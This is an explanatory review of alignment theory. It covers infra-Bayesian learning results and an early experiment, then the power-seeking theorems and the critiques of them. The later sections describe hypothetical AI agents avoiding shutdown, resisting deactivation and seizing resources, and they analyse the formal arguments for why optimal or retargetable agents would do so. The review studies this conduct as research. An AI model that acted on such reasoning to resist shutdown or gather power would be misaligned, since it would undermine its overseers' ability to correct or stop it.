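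For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new method reduces the factor D_Z² to D_Z, which matches the best results for ordinary linear bandits. For tasks with h steps, s states and a actions, it gives a regret bound of Õ(h√(s³aN)) over N episodes. The best earlier bound was Õ(h²(saN²)^(1/3)), though one factor of h there comes from a different limit on the rewards. Ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when N exceeds s⁷a, which is 40 million episodes for a task with 10 states and 4 actions. The better rate is a theoretical advance, but it would be of little practical help in training a robot today.

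The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems, as Appel and Kosoy acknowledge. They left open whether any algorithm could achieve the √N rate for these tasks in reasonable computing time.

### Predictions with more than one right answer

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, removed the probabilities to see what incomplete hypotheses do on their own. The learner sees a case x, predicts a set of labels A and then sees the actual label y. If h is the true hypothesis and h(x) is the set of labels that it allows, the prediction is correct when

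y ∈ A ⊆ h(x).

The learner is overconfident if it leaves out the actual label, and underconfident if it includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a program that compresses Python files might learn which symbols can follow the text so far. After "2=" at the start of a file, only another "=" is legal. After "2==", many symbols are legal, and the program shouldn't try to guess which one the programmer will type.

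When each hypothesis gives a single label, the best possible learner's number of mistakes over N cases either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that when hypotheses give sets of labels, there is exactly one more case, in which the number of mistakes grows roughly as √N.

Incomplete hypotheses can also be much harder to tell apart. One of her examples has n positions and n hypotheses. Each hypothesis requires the label 1 at one position and allows 0 or 1 everywhere else. At a position the learner hasn't settled, predicting only 1 may be overconfident, and predicting "0 or 1" may be underconfident. A mistake may rule out only one hypothesis, so the learner can make up to n − 1 mistakes. With 1,024 hypotheses, that is 1,023 mistakes. If each hypothesis predicted a single label at every position, the learner would never need to make more than 10.

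The setting is narrower than infra-Bayesianism because it has no rewards and, in this paper, no noise. But the paper shows that vague hypotheses, which an agent needs in a complicated world, can take far more experience to learn than precise ones.

### How much computing does it take?

None of these results gave an efficient algorithm for problems with many unknown quantities. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found one for a special case of the bandits in the thesis. The arms and the possible outcomes must each form a ball, and each hypothesis must consist of linear equations that connect them. The algorithm's computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds, N, and its regret is Õ(√N). No algorithm can do much better, because the special case includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √N is known to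 be the limit.

Their first version plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before it updates, and its regret grows as N^(2/3). The improved version, which GPT-6 Astra found using the authors' notes, updates as soon as the outcomes stray too far from the learner's predictions. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 10,000 for the first version and 1,000 for the improved one.

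Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious restriction, because the probabilities of any list of separate outcomes form a simplex. Another change is to let the arms form a shape with many flat faces. In both cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find its best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

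### The first experiment

Until 2026, infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theory. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe their program as the first proof of concept for decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The program stores an infradistribution as a short list of measures and constants and updates them with a version of Kosoy and Appel's rule. With only one measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test bandit problems, which is a good sign that the code is correct.

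In one test, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, because it guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, the agent averages 0.3 less per round than the first arm would give. The team compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme case. Those that play the first arm because of this certainty can average 0.5 less per round than the second arm would give. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent that thought all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also play the second arm, so the comparison is rather unfair to Bayesians.

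They also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, either $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and predictors of varying accuracy. Taking only the opaque box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested. But the program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn. The agent in Kosoy and Appel's analysis also had nothing to learn.

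In the most informative test, the agent chooses between two arms without knowing which is better. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The reported numbers are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 rounds. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent uses no such probability and prepares for the worse of the two possibilities.

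| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian's initial probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with a correct prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was nearly the worst possible, equivalent to playing the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, because any arm that looked better might be the trap. This excessive caution comes from putting too much into one hypothesis. An agent that gave "safe" and "risky" separate weights would be bolder, but it would need a prior over them, as the Bayesian does.

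The Bayesian's prior also had to be very wrong to cause the disaster. On average, pulling the trapped arm yields about 10 less reward in a risky world than in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which arm was better would avoid the trapped arm if the probability of a risky world was above 4%, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. The true world was always among the Bayesian's hypotheses, so the experiment tested a bad prior rather than nonrealizability.

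### Who uses the theory?

The later papers form a fairly closed group linked by citations. The general regret bounds and the work on computing time both start from the 2024 thesis, which *Ambiguous Online Learning* cites as related work. Kosoy wrote or co-wrote all four.

The experiment came from a different group, fourteen joint first authors mentored by Paul Rapoport in SPAR, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. The people who implemented the theory seem to have learned it from forum posts. Five of the fourteen works in the paper's reference list are about infra-Bayesianism: two of the founding posts, two of Gelb's introductions and Kosoy's 2023 status report. The list doesn't include the thesis or the general regret bounds, although the team was also working on bandits.

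Learning theorists outside alignment have at least examined some of the work. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a prominent learning theorist, supervised the thesis, and the Conference on Learning Theory published Appel and Kosoy's paper in 2025. This is better evidence that the mathematics is sound than anything the Long-Term Future Fund had in 2020, but not evidence that other people are building on it. The infra-Bayesianism entry in nLab, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, has a few sentences on the theory and was last revised in May 2023.

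Much of the other use has been educational. One example is Malyasova's preparation for SERI MATS. That programme also produced *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post that compares the theory's guarantees with those of classical learning theory and mostly leaves out the more advanced mathematics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists a grant of £9,600 to Lukas Holter Melgaard in June 2022 for a three-month summary of Kosoy's theory. It also lists Rapoport's grant of $9,000 in October 2023 for research on population games, which model strategic choices in large groups. That small grant may have had an indirect effect, since Rapoport was mentoring the first experiment less than three years later.

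### Who paid for the later work?

Appel and Kosoy thank MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. EA Funds was part of Effective Ventures when the Long-Term Future Fund approved Kosoy's second grant, so the fund probably helped pay for this paper. By 2026, Kosoy and Pathak were thanking only ARIA and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Neither acknowledgment includes the amount given or what the funders asked for in return.

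These funders are much larger than the Long-Term Future Fund, and a government agency's support suggests that the programme had become respectable outside effective altruism, though it doesn't show that the early grants caused this. MIRI was also supporting Kosoy, and might have paid more if the fund had paid less.

### Does it matter for deep learning?

People who train neural networks have good reasons to doubt that these results apply to their work. An infra-Bayesian agent works out the worst case under each of its explicit hypotheses, whereas a neural network gets its behaviour from gradient descent, the standard training method, and isn't given a list of hypotheses. None of the theorems above shows that gradient descent produces an agent that reasons about worst cases, or explains what it produces instead. Aryal and colleagues say that large collections of hypotheses, continuous states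 and function approximation (which is what neural networks do) remain open problems for their approach.

Larger sets of hypotheses may also lead to stranger behaviour. A person quickly learns that a hot stove burns, but an agent with a very rich set of hypotheses may never be sure that it should avoid the stove, because under some of them touching it has a benefit that the agent hasn't yet seen. To keep its regret low under those hypotheses too, the agent may have to touch the stove again from time to time.

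The hardness results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Finding the weights that best fit a neural network to its training data is also NP-hard, even for very small networks, yet gradient descent works well in practice. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the cases people care about may be easier. However, infra-Bayesianism has only one experiment, with two-armed bandits, to weigh against its hardness results, whereas deep learning has thousands of practical successes.

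The complaint that hardly anyone can check the work was more justified in 2023, when Habryka could find nobody to explain it to him. Readers can now start with *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* or a set of exercises that lets them reconstruct much of the theory. The recent papers are still hard to read, but they use the standard language of learning theory, which many more people know.

In her interview with Filan, Kosoy said the theory was meant for nonrealizability in reinforcement learning, and then added "or in the theory of reinforcement learning". She has never presented it as a description of neural networks. She argues that it is relevant because it addresses a problem that any AI will face, however people build it. Kosoy and Pathak argue that alignment is at its core a learning problem, in which AIs must serve their users while knowing only part of what the users and the other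 AIs want or will do. They think existing learning theory is probably not enough for this because of nonrealizability.

They illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may lie outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Neural networks that interact with people and with one another face the same problem.

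This is a good argument that nonrealizability matters for deep learning, but a weaker argument for handling it with infra-Bayesianism. Networks often do well already in a world they can't model exactly. Engineers who want protection against the worst case can also use robust reinforcement learning, an older field that trains agents against the least favourable of a set of models. Aryal and colleagues discuss that field as closely related, but tested their agent only against Bayesian ones. Comparing it with a robust learner, on a problem where the truth lies outside every precise hypothesis, would give much better evidence about whether people who train networks should learn the theory.

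## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove that a very capable AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and a system that is switched off can reach hardly any. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. "Instrumental" means that the system seeks resources only as a means to its goal. In an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the Earth into computers to help it find a proof.

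Other researchers found this far-fetched. Some thought people were projecting human drives onto machines. Others expected intelligent machines to cooperate with people, because trade is useful for most goals too. Turner and his co-authors proved that the claim does not depend on human drives in certain simple worlds, where keeping more options open is best for at least half of an agent's possible goals, in a particular sense of "half". They did not prove that the systems people train will have such goals.

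### The 2016 model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares stated the argument mathematically before Turner did, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Both had ties to MIRI, where Soares was executive director. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in every region at each step, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. Each region's final state has a utility, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest total utility.

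Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that the region's utility is the same whatever happens there. If the agent can extract resources from the region, recover anything it spends doing so, and achieve more utility elsewhere than it could without those resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The proof is short, because the agent can always improve on a plan that leaves the region alone.

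Another theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. Let Δu be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. The agent still takes the resources if they let it achieve more than u + Δu elsewhere. For example, if u is 100 and the resources let the agent achieve 130 elsewhere, it takes them when Δu is 20, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it takes them when Δu is 40.

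Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy destroys all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it destroys bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. In either case, people who lived there and wanted some other pattern would lose it.

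The model is a good answer to the argument that powerful machines would leave people alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. An agent that can collect energy in the asteroid belt has no reason to stop there if it can also collect some on Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the energy available from an average square metre of land at roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and 100 million joules of stored chemical energy. The agent would leave this energy alone only if taking it used more resources than it yielded. Similarly, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

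They admit that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who found Omohundro's argument obvious. The model also can't represent the agent's own death well, because the agent is outside the universe it acts on. More importantly, the theorems concern one agent with one utility function. They give conditions under which that agent takes resources, but don't show how many utility functions meet those conditions, so the word "most" in the informal claim was still unproven.

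### How to measure power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) aimed to provide the count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2021, and its acknowledgements list the Long-Term Future Fund among Turner's funders. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Ngo named, was involved, which is some evidence that the project appealed to people outside MIRI's school.

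A small example can explain the main results. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters state A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it enters a lobby, where it must choose state B, C or D and then stay in that state forever. States that an agent can never leave are called absorbing. The designer gives each state a reward, which the robot receives at every step it spends there.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

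POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where:

- R is a reward function, which gives every state a reward, and R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient agent.
- V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from s under R.
- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. It stands for the range of goals the agent might have.

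The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In A, the robot earns R(A) forever, so V* is R(A)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(A) leaves γR(A)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R(A), which averages 1/2. From the lobby, the robot goes to whichever of B, C and D has the highest reward. The same calculation gives that highest reward, which averages 3/4. POWER is therefore 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average, so going right is the power-seeking action.

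For a patient agent, a large loss of POWER has to come from a step that is hard to undo. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a robot that walks into the next room and can walk straight back changes its POWER by at most 0.01. If the door locks for good behind it, the change can be much larger.

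The definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal, which sometimes gives odd results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version based on the policies the agent actually knows. In one example, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 if rewards are uniformly distributed. This rises to 3/4 when it has learned to reach three of the five end states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five.

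POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only goal considered gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 everywhere else, A has a POWER of 1 and the lobby has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues wanted to say, without choosing a distribution, that the right offers more power, so they needed a precise meaning for "most".

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Any four distinct rewards, such as 10, 9, 8 and 0, can be placed on A, B, C and D in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. For a perfectly patient robot, only the final state's reward matters, because the robot spends almost all its time there. It goes left if the 10 is on A and right otherwise. With the 10 on A, the other three rewards can be placed in six ways, so left is optimal in 6 of the 24 cases and right in the other 18.

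An *orbit* is the set of reward functions that result from shuffling the same rewards among the states. The shuffles also move the rewards of the fork and the lobby, so six distinct rewards have 720 arrangements. Going right is optimal in 540 of them, which is still three quarters.

"Most reward functions favour right" means that in every orbit

number of arrangements where only right is optimal ≥ number where only left is optimal.

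This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows equal counts for the two sides, and ties count for neither. If the four rewards are 10, 10, 8 and 0, there are only 12 different arrangements. Right alone is optimal in six. In the other six, A holds one of the 10s and both directions are equally good, so Left is never the only optimal direction.

However, the inequality has to hold in every orbit. An average over all reward functions could hide a group of natural-looking goals for which left is usually optimal, but here no such group can consist of whole orbits. If a reward function makes left optimal, at least one rearrangement of the same rewards makes right optimal.

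The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward function, expressed as a probability distribution over reward functions. The orbit then contains every shuffled version of that distribution. If the rewards are independent and all follow the same distribution, shuffling changes nothing and the orbit has one member. The theorem then implies that, for that distribution, right is at least as likely to be optimal as left. For the robot, the probabilities are 3/4 for right and 1/4 for left.

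This 3/4 matches the lobby's POWER only because the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If they were uniform between 0 and 10, the lobby's POWER would be 7.5, but the probability that right is optimal would still be 3/4.

### The symmetry condition

The proof swaps the rewards of A and B. If left is optimal for some reward function, A has the highest reward. After the swap, B has the highest reward and right is optimal. Two different reward functions never become the same one, because repeating the swap recovers the original. Every arrangement that makes left optimal therefore has its own partner that makes right optimal, so left can't be optimal for more of the orbit than right.

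The swap works because the options on the right contain a copy of the option on the left. For a patient agent, the theorem compares long-run patterns of behaviour, each described by the share of time the agent spends in each state. There are two conditions:

- Relabelling the states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger set. The relabelling must undo itself when repeated, as a swap does.
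- Any other patterns that could be optimal involve none of the states in these two sets.

In the example, the smaller set is "always in A" and the larger set is "always in B", "always in C" and "always in D". These are the only patterns. Because going right offers more patterns than a copy of the smaller set requires, there are also orbits in which more reward functions favor going right than going left.

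### When the symmetry fails

Suppose the robot no longer chooses in the lobby but is sent at random to B, C or D, with probability 1/3 each. Going right can still end in any of three states, but it now has only one long-run pattern, a lottery over all three. No relabelling turns "always in A" into a lottery, so the theorem does not apply.

Its conclusion can also be false. With rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0, going right is worth the average of the three rewards there. If A holds the 8, this average is 19/3, or about 6.3, so left is better. Left is also better if A holds the 9 or the 10, and is worse only if A holds the 0. Left is therefore optimal in 18 of the 24 cases, the reverse of the earlier result. The lobby's POWER falls to 1/2, the same as A's, because having several possible outcomes gives the robot no power unless it can choose among them.

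Impatience can also break the symmetry. The robot reaches A in one step but needs two steps to reach B, C or D. At γ = 0.5, the lobby's reward counts as much as all later rewards on the right combined. Suppose the six states carry fines of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, in some order. Left is then better unless A's fine is larger than both the lobby's fine and the smallest fine among B, C and D. Left is therefore optimal in 396 of the 720 arrangements.

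A second lobby between the fork and A would restore the symmetry. Swapping the two lobbies, and A with B, would then turn the route on the left into a route on the right. For cases like this, Turner and colleagues prove that right wins at every level of patience. Few real environments have routes that match step by step, so the result for patient agents is more widely useful.

The action that leads to less POWER can also be better for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first state gives access to three places to stay, and the second gives quicker access to two of the same three. Going to the first state is worthwhile only if its extra place has the highest reward, which happens with a probability of 1/3, so the second state is better for most goals. The swap argument cannot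 show that the action with more POWER is better for most goals in this example because the two sets of options overlap.

### Why staying switched on counts as power

The theorem applies to shutdown if A is the state in which somebody has switched the robot off. The robot then stays off and can never reach B, C or D. A patient robot avoids this state in 18 of the 24 cases, although nobody gave it a preference for staying on. Turner and colleagues make the same point about Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. With the game's usual rules but arbitrary rewards, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient player not to die immediately, because a living player can still reach thousands of other situations.

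The underlying result is that patient agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. That includes B, which the robot also avoids in 18 of the 24 cases. Shutdown is special because the robot gives up all its other options at once. The theorem gives no reason to expect the robot to avoid a state it can pass through and leave, such as standing idle in the middle of a room.

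The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If it had five absorbing "off" states on the left and only B, C and D on the other side, the left would have more options and the proof would favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues' reading is natural when "off" is one outcome among very many, as it would be for a robot with a lot of things to do. But the modeller chooses how to divide up the states before the theorem applies.

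In their discussion, they go further and write that patient agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their model has no separate people or rival agents, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

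### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might have little bearing on them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swap argument works without optimality, as long as the decision-maker is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it to many different outcomes.

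Let L be the set containing A, and let R be the set containing B, C and D. Write p(R | θ) for the probability that the decision-maker ends up in R when its parameter is θ. The parameter might be a reward function, but it could be any setting that somebody can shuffle. The decision-maker is n-retargetable from L to R if each orbit has n shuffles that meet three conditions for every θ in the orbit that makes L more likely than R:

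1. Each shuffle makes R more likely than L.
2. Each shuffled parameter is still among the parameters under consideration.
3. Different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones.

The main theorem is that, in every orbit,

number of θ with p(R | θ) > p(L | θ) ≥ n × number of θ with p(R | θ) < p(L | θ).

The proof uses the earlier argument with n partners instead of one, so R is at least as likely as L for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. The optimal robot is 3-retargetable because it can swap A's reward with that of B, C or D. Each of the six arrangements that favour left therefore has three partners that favour right, making exactly 18 in total. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that right would win at least as often as left. Turner and colleagues had already asked whether more swaps would give a stronger result.

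A *satisficer*, one kind of decision-maker that doesn't optimise, picks at random from all the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose the rewards are 10, 9, 8 and 0, and it accepts any reward of at least 8.5. If A holds the 10 or the 9, the satisficer is equally likely to go left or right. If A holds the 8 or the 0, it always goes right. The table gives the results for this and other rules with the same rewards.

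| How the robot chooses an end state | Right more likely | Equally likely | Left more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random among rewards of at least 8.5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| With probability proportional to e^(reward/10) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| At random, ignoring rewards | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The last rule is the only one that is not retargetable from L to R, because changing the rewards does not affect it. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the inequality holds for any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set contains n suitable copies of the smaller one. They also prove it for a quantilizer that picks at random from a fixed share of the best outcomes, so making an agent optimise less hard may not stop it from seeking power.

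The table also shows that "seek" can have a very weak meaning here. A robot that picks an end state at random goes right three times out of four because three of the four states are there. It has no goal and would not resist anyone who blocked its way. A robot that looks for the lowest reward goes right as often as one that looks for the highest. The theorem counts where decision-makers end up and does not measure how hard they would work to get there.

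### Actions, outcomes and Montezuma's Revenge

The result depends on what the shuffles rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts with five actions, including "down". If the rewards are assigned to the actions themselves, a rule that takes the action with the highest reward is 4-retargetable away from "down", so it chooses another action for at least four fifths of each orbit.

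Suppose that every action except "down" kills the player. The rule that is retargetable over actions will usually choose death. An optimal player whose rewards belong to later situations will usually choose "down", because that keeps more situations within reach. The two kinds of retargetability therefore favour opposite choices. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice. People who want a robot to clean a room care about the state of the room, not which motor the robot moves first.

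They then consider an agent that learns the game by trial and error and receives a fixed reward for each kind of item it holds at the end. Suppose it can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, where it can also find a sword. Each kind of item has a different positive reward. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their rewards would then produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. The training process is therefore retargetable away from the first room.

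The argument requires an algorithm good enough to find the sword. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so nobody can retarget it this way. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power in the real world. The step from one game to the real world is plausible, since people want algorithms that can learn many tasks, but no theorem supports it.

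Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the two papers as consecutive chapters. It introduces the second as a translation of the theory from optimal policies to "learned, real-world policies", which overstates the result. The general theorem would apply to a learned policy if somebody showed that the training process was retargetable, but the paper's argument about learning algorithms is only semi-formal and concerns a video game.

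### What the two papers assume

| | Turner and colleagues | Turner and Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| World | A finite MDP whose current state the agent can see | Sets of outcomes, which need not come from an MDP |
| Decision-maker | Follows an optimal policy | Any rule that is retargetable from the smaller set to the larger one |
| Goal | A reward for each state | Any parameter that shuffles can act on |
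| Patience | Perfect patience for the shutdown result; any γ under a stricter symmetry condition | No general requirement |
| Structure | The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one | There are n shuffles that meet the three conditions |
| Guarantee | Right wins at least as much of each orbit as left | Right wins at least n times as much of each orbit as left |

Some of these assumptions are less restrictive than they look. The 2021 theorems allow random events, although irregular ones often break the symmetry. The 2022 theorem doesn't require a finite world, but Turner and Tadepalli could not see how to apply it to infinite worlds that the agent only partly observes, which are closer to what a real robot would face.

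Both papers count every member of an orbit equally, so the figure of 18 in 24 is not a 75% chance that a real system will seek power. Suppose a designer would only write reward functions that put the 10 on A. There are six such functions, and all of them favour left. Swapping A's reward with B's gives a function that the designer would never write, so the second condition for retargetability fails and the theorem guarantees nothing.

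Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write good reward functions, and that some members of an orbit may be much more likely in practice than others. They argue only that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Neither paper estimates how often people choose such reward functions, or measures which reward functions people have used in training.

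The papers don't establish what training does with a reward function either. The 2021 model defines the reward function as the agent's goal, but in training it is a signal used to adjust a network, which may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that they treat rewards as a trained agent's goals "somewhat loosely." They speculate that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

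## How were the power-seeking theorems used, extended and criticised?

People worried about AI risk mostly cited the power-seeking theorems to support an argument they already accepted about what trained AI systems will do. The theorems, however, are about counts of goals in small model worlds. Researchers later tried to narrow this gap, and several philosophers argued that it remains wide. Turner himself came to think that he had misunderstood what rewards do in training and had spent thousands of hours on the theorems as a result.

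### Did the citations match the proofs?

A leading version of the argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith argues from six claims about the years up to 2070. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses them in roughly this form:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an acceptable cost.
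2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. In the end they will disempower humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith argues informally for the fourth claim. Power is useful for pursuing objectives, so an AI with problematic objectives will by default have a reason to seek it. Turner's theorems support this step in worlds with the right symmetry. They don't support the third claim, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that training systems not to seek power isn't that hard if people try.

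Richard Ngo, the sceptic whose doctorate the Long-Term Future Fund offered to support, makes a similar case in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). He argues that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned AGIs could gain control of key levers of power. Only the first of these claims resembles what Turner proved.

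Some summaries state the theorems more loosely. Turner and Tadepalli write in their abstract that, in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power, but they leave out the symmetry condition. The 2021 paper contains a fully observable example where the state with less POWER is better for most goals. A public explainer, *What are the power-seeking theorems?*, gives roughly the right definition of POWER but adds that dying is rarely rewarding for an agent. That claim is a guess about which rewards people choose. In the robot example, the "off" state has the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements.

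*Power-Seeking AI*, an unsigned online summary from EA Crux Project, makes the strongest claim, attributing power-seeking to the mathematics of optimisation rather than to flaws in how people build systems. But the theorems don't determine which reward function the designer chooses, and every orbit may contain reward functions for which shutting down is the best action.

Thorstad, a critic of the theorems, mistakenly includes in his list of follow-up theorems a 2020 book chapter about merging with AI and radical brain enhancement. Its authors are Susan Schneider and Cody Turner, not Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems.

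The 2021 paper was useful for starting conversations. A researcher told Turner that they often sent colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to the paper because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's essay. The link to policy is less direct. Thorstad mentions Britain's 2023 AI summit and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, but as signs of concern about existential risk in general, and neither is evidence that any legislator relied on Turner's proofs.

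### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar try to extend the theorems from possible goals to the goals agents learn in training. They accept that an agent may not learn to pursue the reward it was trained on, and that training doesn't pick goals at random from all the possible ones.

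Their main idea is the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They use the video game CoinRun as an example. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, agents trained this way ignored the coin when it was elsewhere and ran to the end.

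Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from this set. They place it in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. The proof swaps the reward of the "off" state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. If n states are suitable for the swap, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set.

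Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar building can switch itself off or walk to one of four rooms, each one step away, and stay there. One of these five states has a reward of 100 and the others have a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward collected at every step is worth ten times as much as the same reward collected once. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the robot receives the reward for being off only once. If "off" has the 100, shutting down is worth 100 and staying in a room is worth 10, so the robot shuts down. If a room has the 100, staying there is worth 1,000, so the robot goes there instead. The robot avoids shutdown in four of the five possible placements of the 100, which is exactly the share that the theorem guarantees.

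A room counts towards n only if the discounted number of visits to it is above 1. This includes rooms up to 22 steps away at a discount factor of 0.9, but only rooms one step away at 0.5. A more patient robot therefore avoids shutdown under more goals.

The result also requires non-negative rewards. If the five states had rewards of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 instead, staying in any room would give a total of −10 or lower and shutting down would give −5 or higher, so the robot would always shut down. The new situation must also have no path back to anything the robot saw in training.

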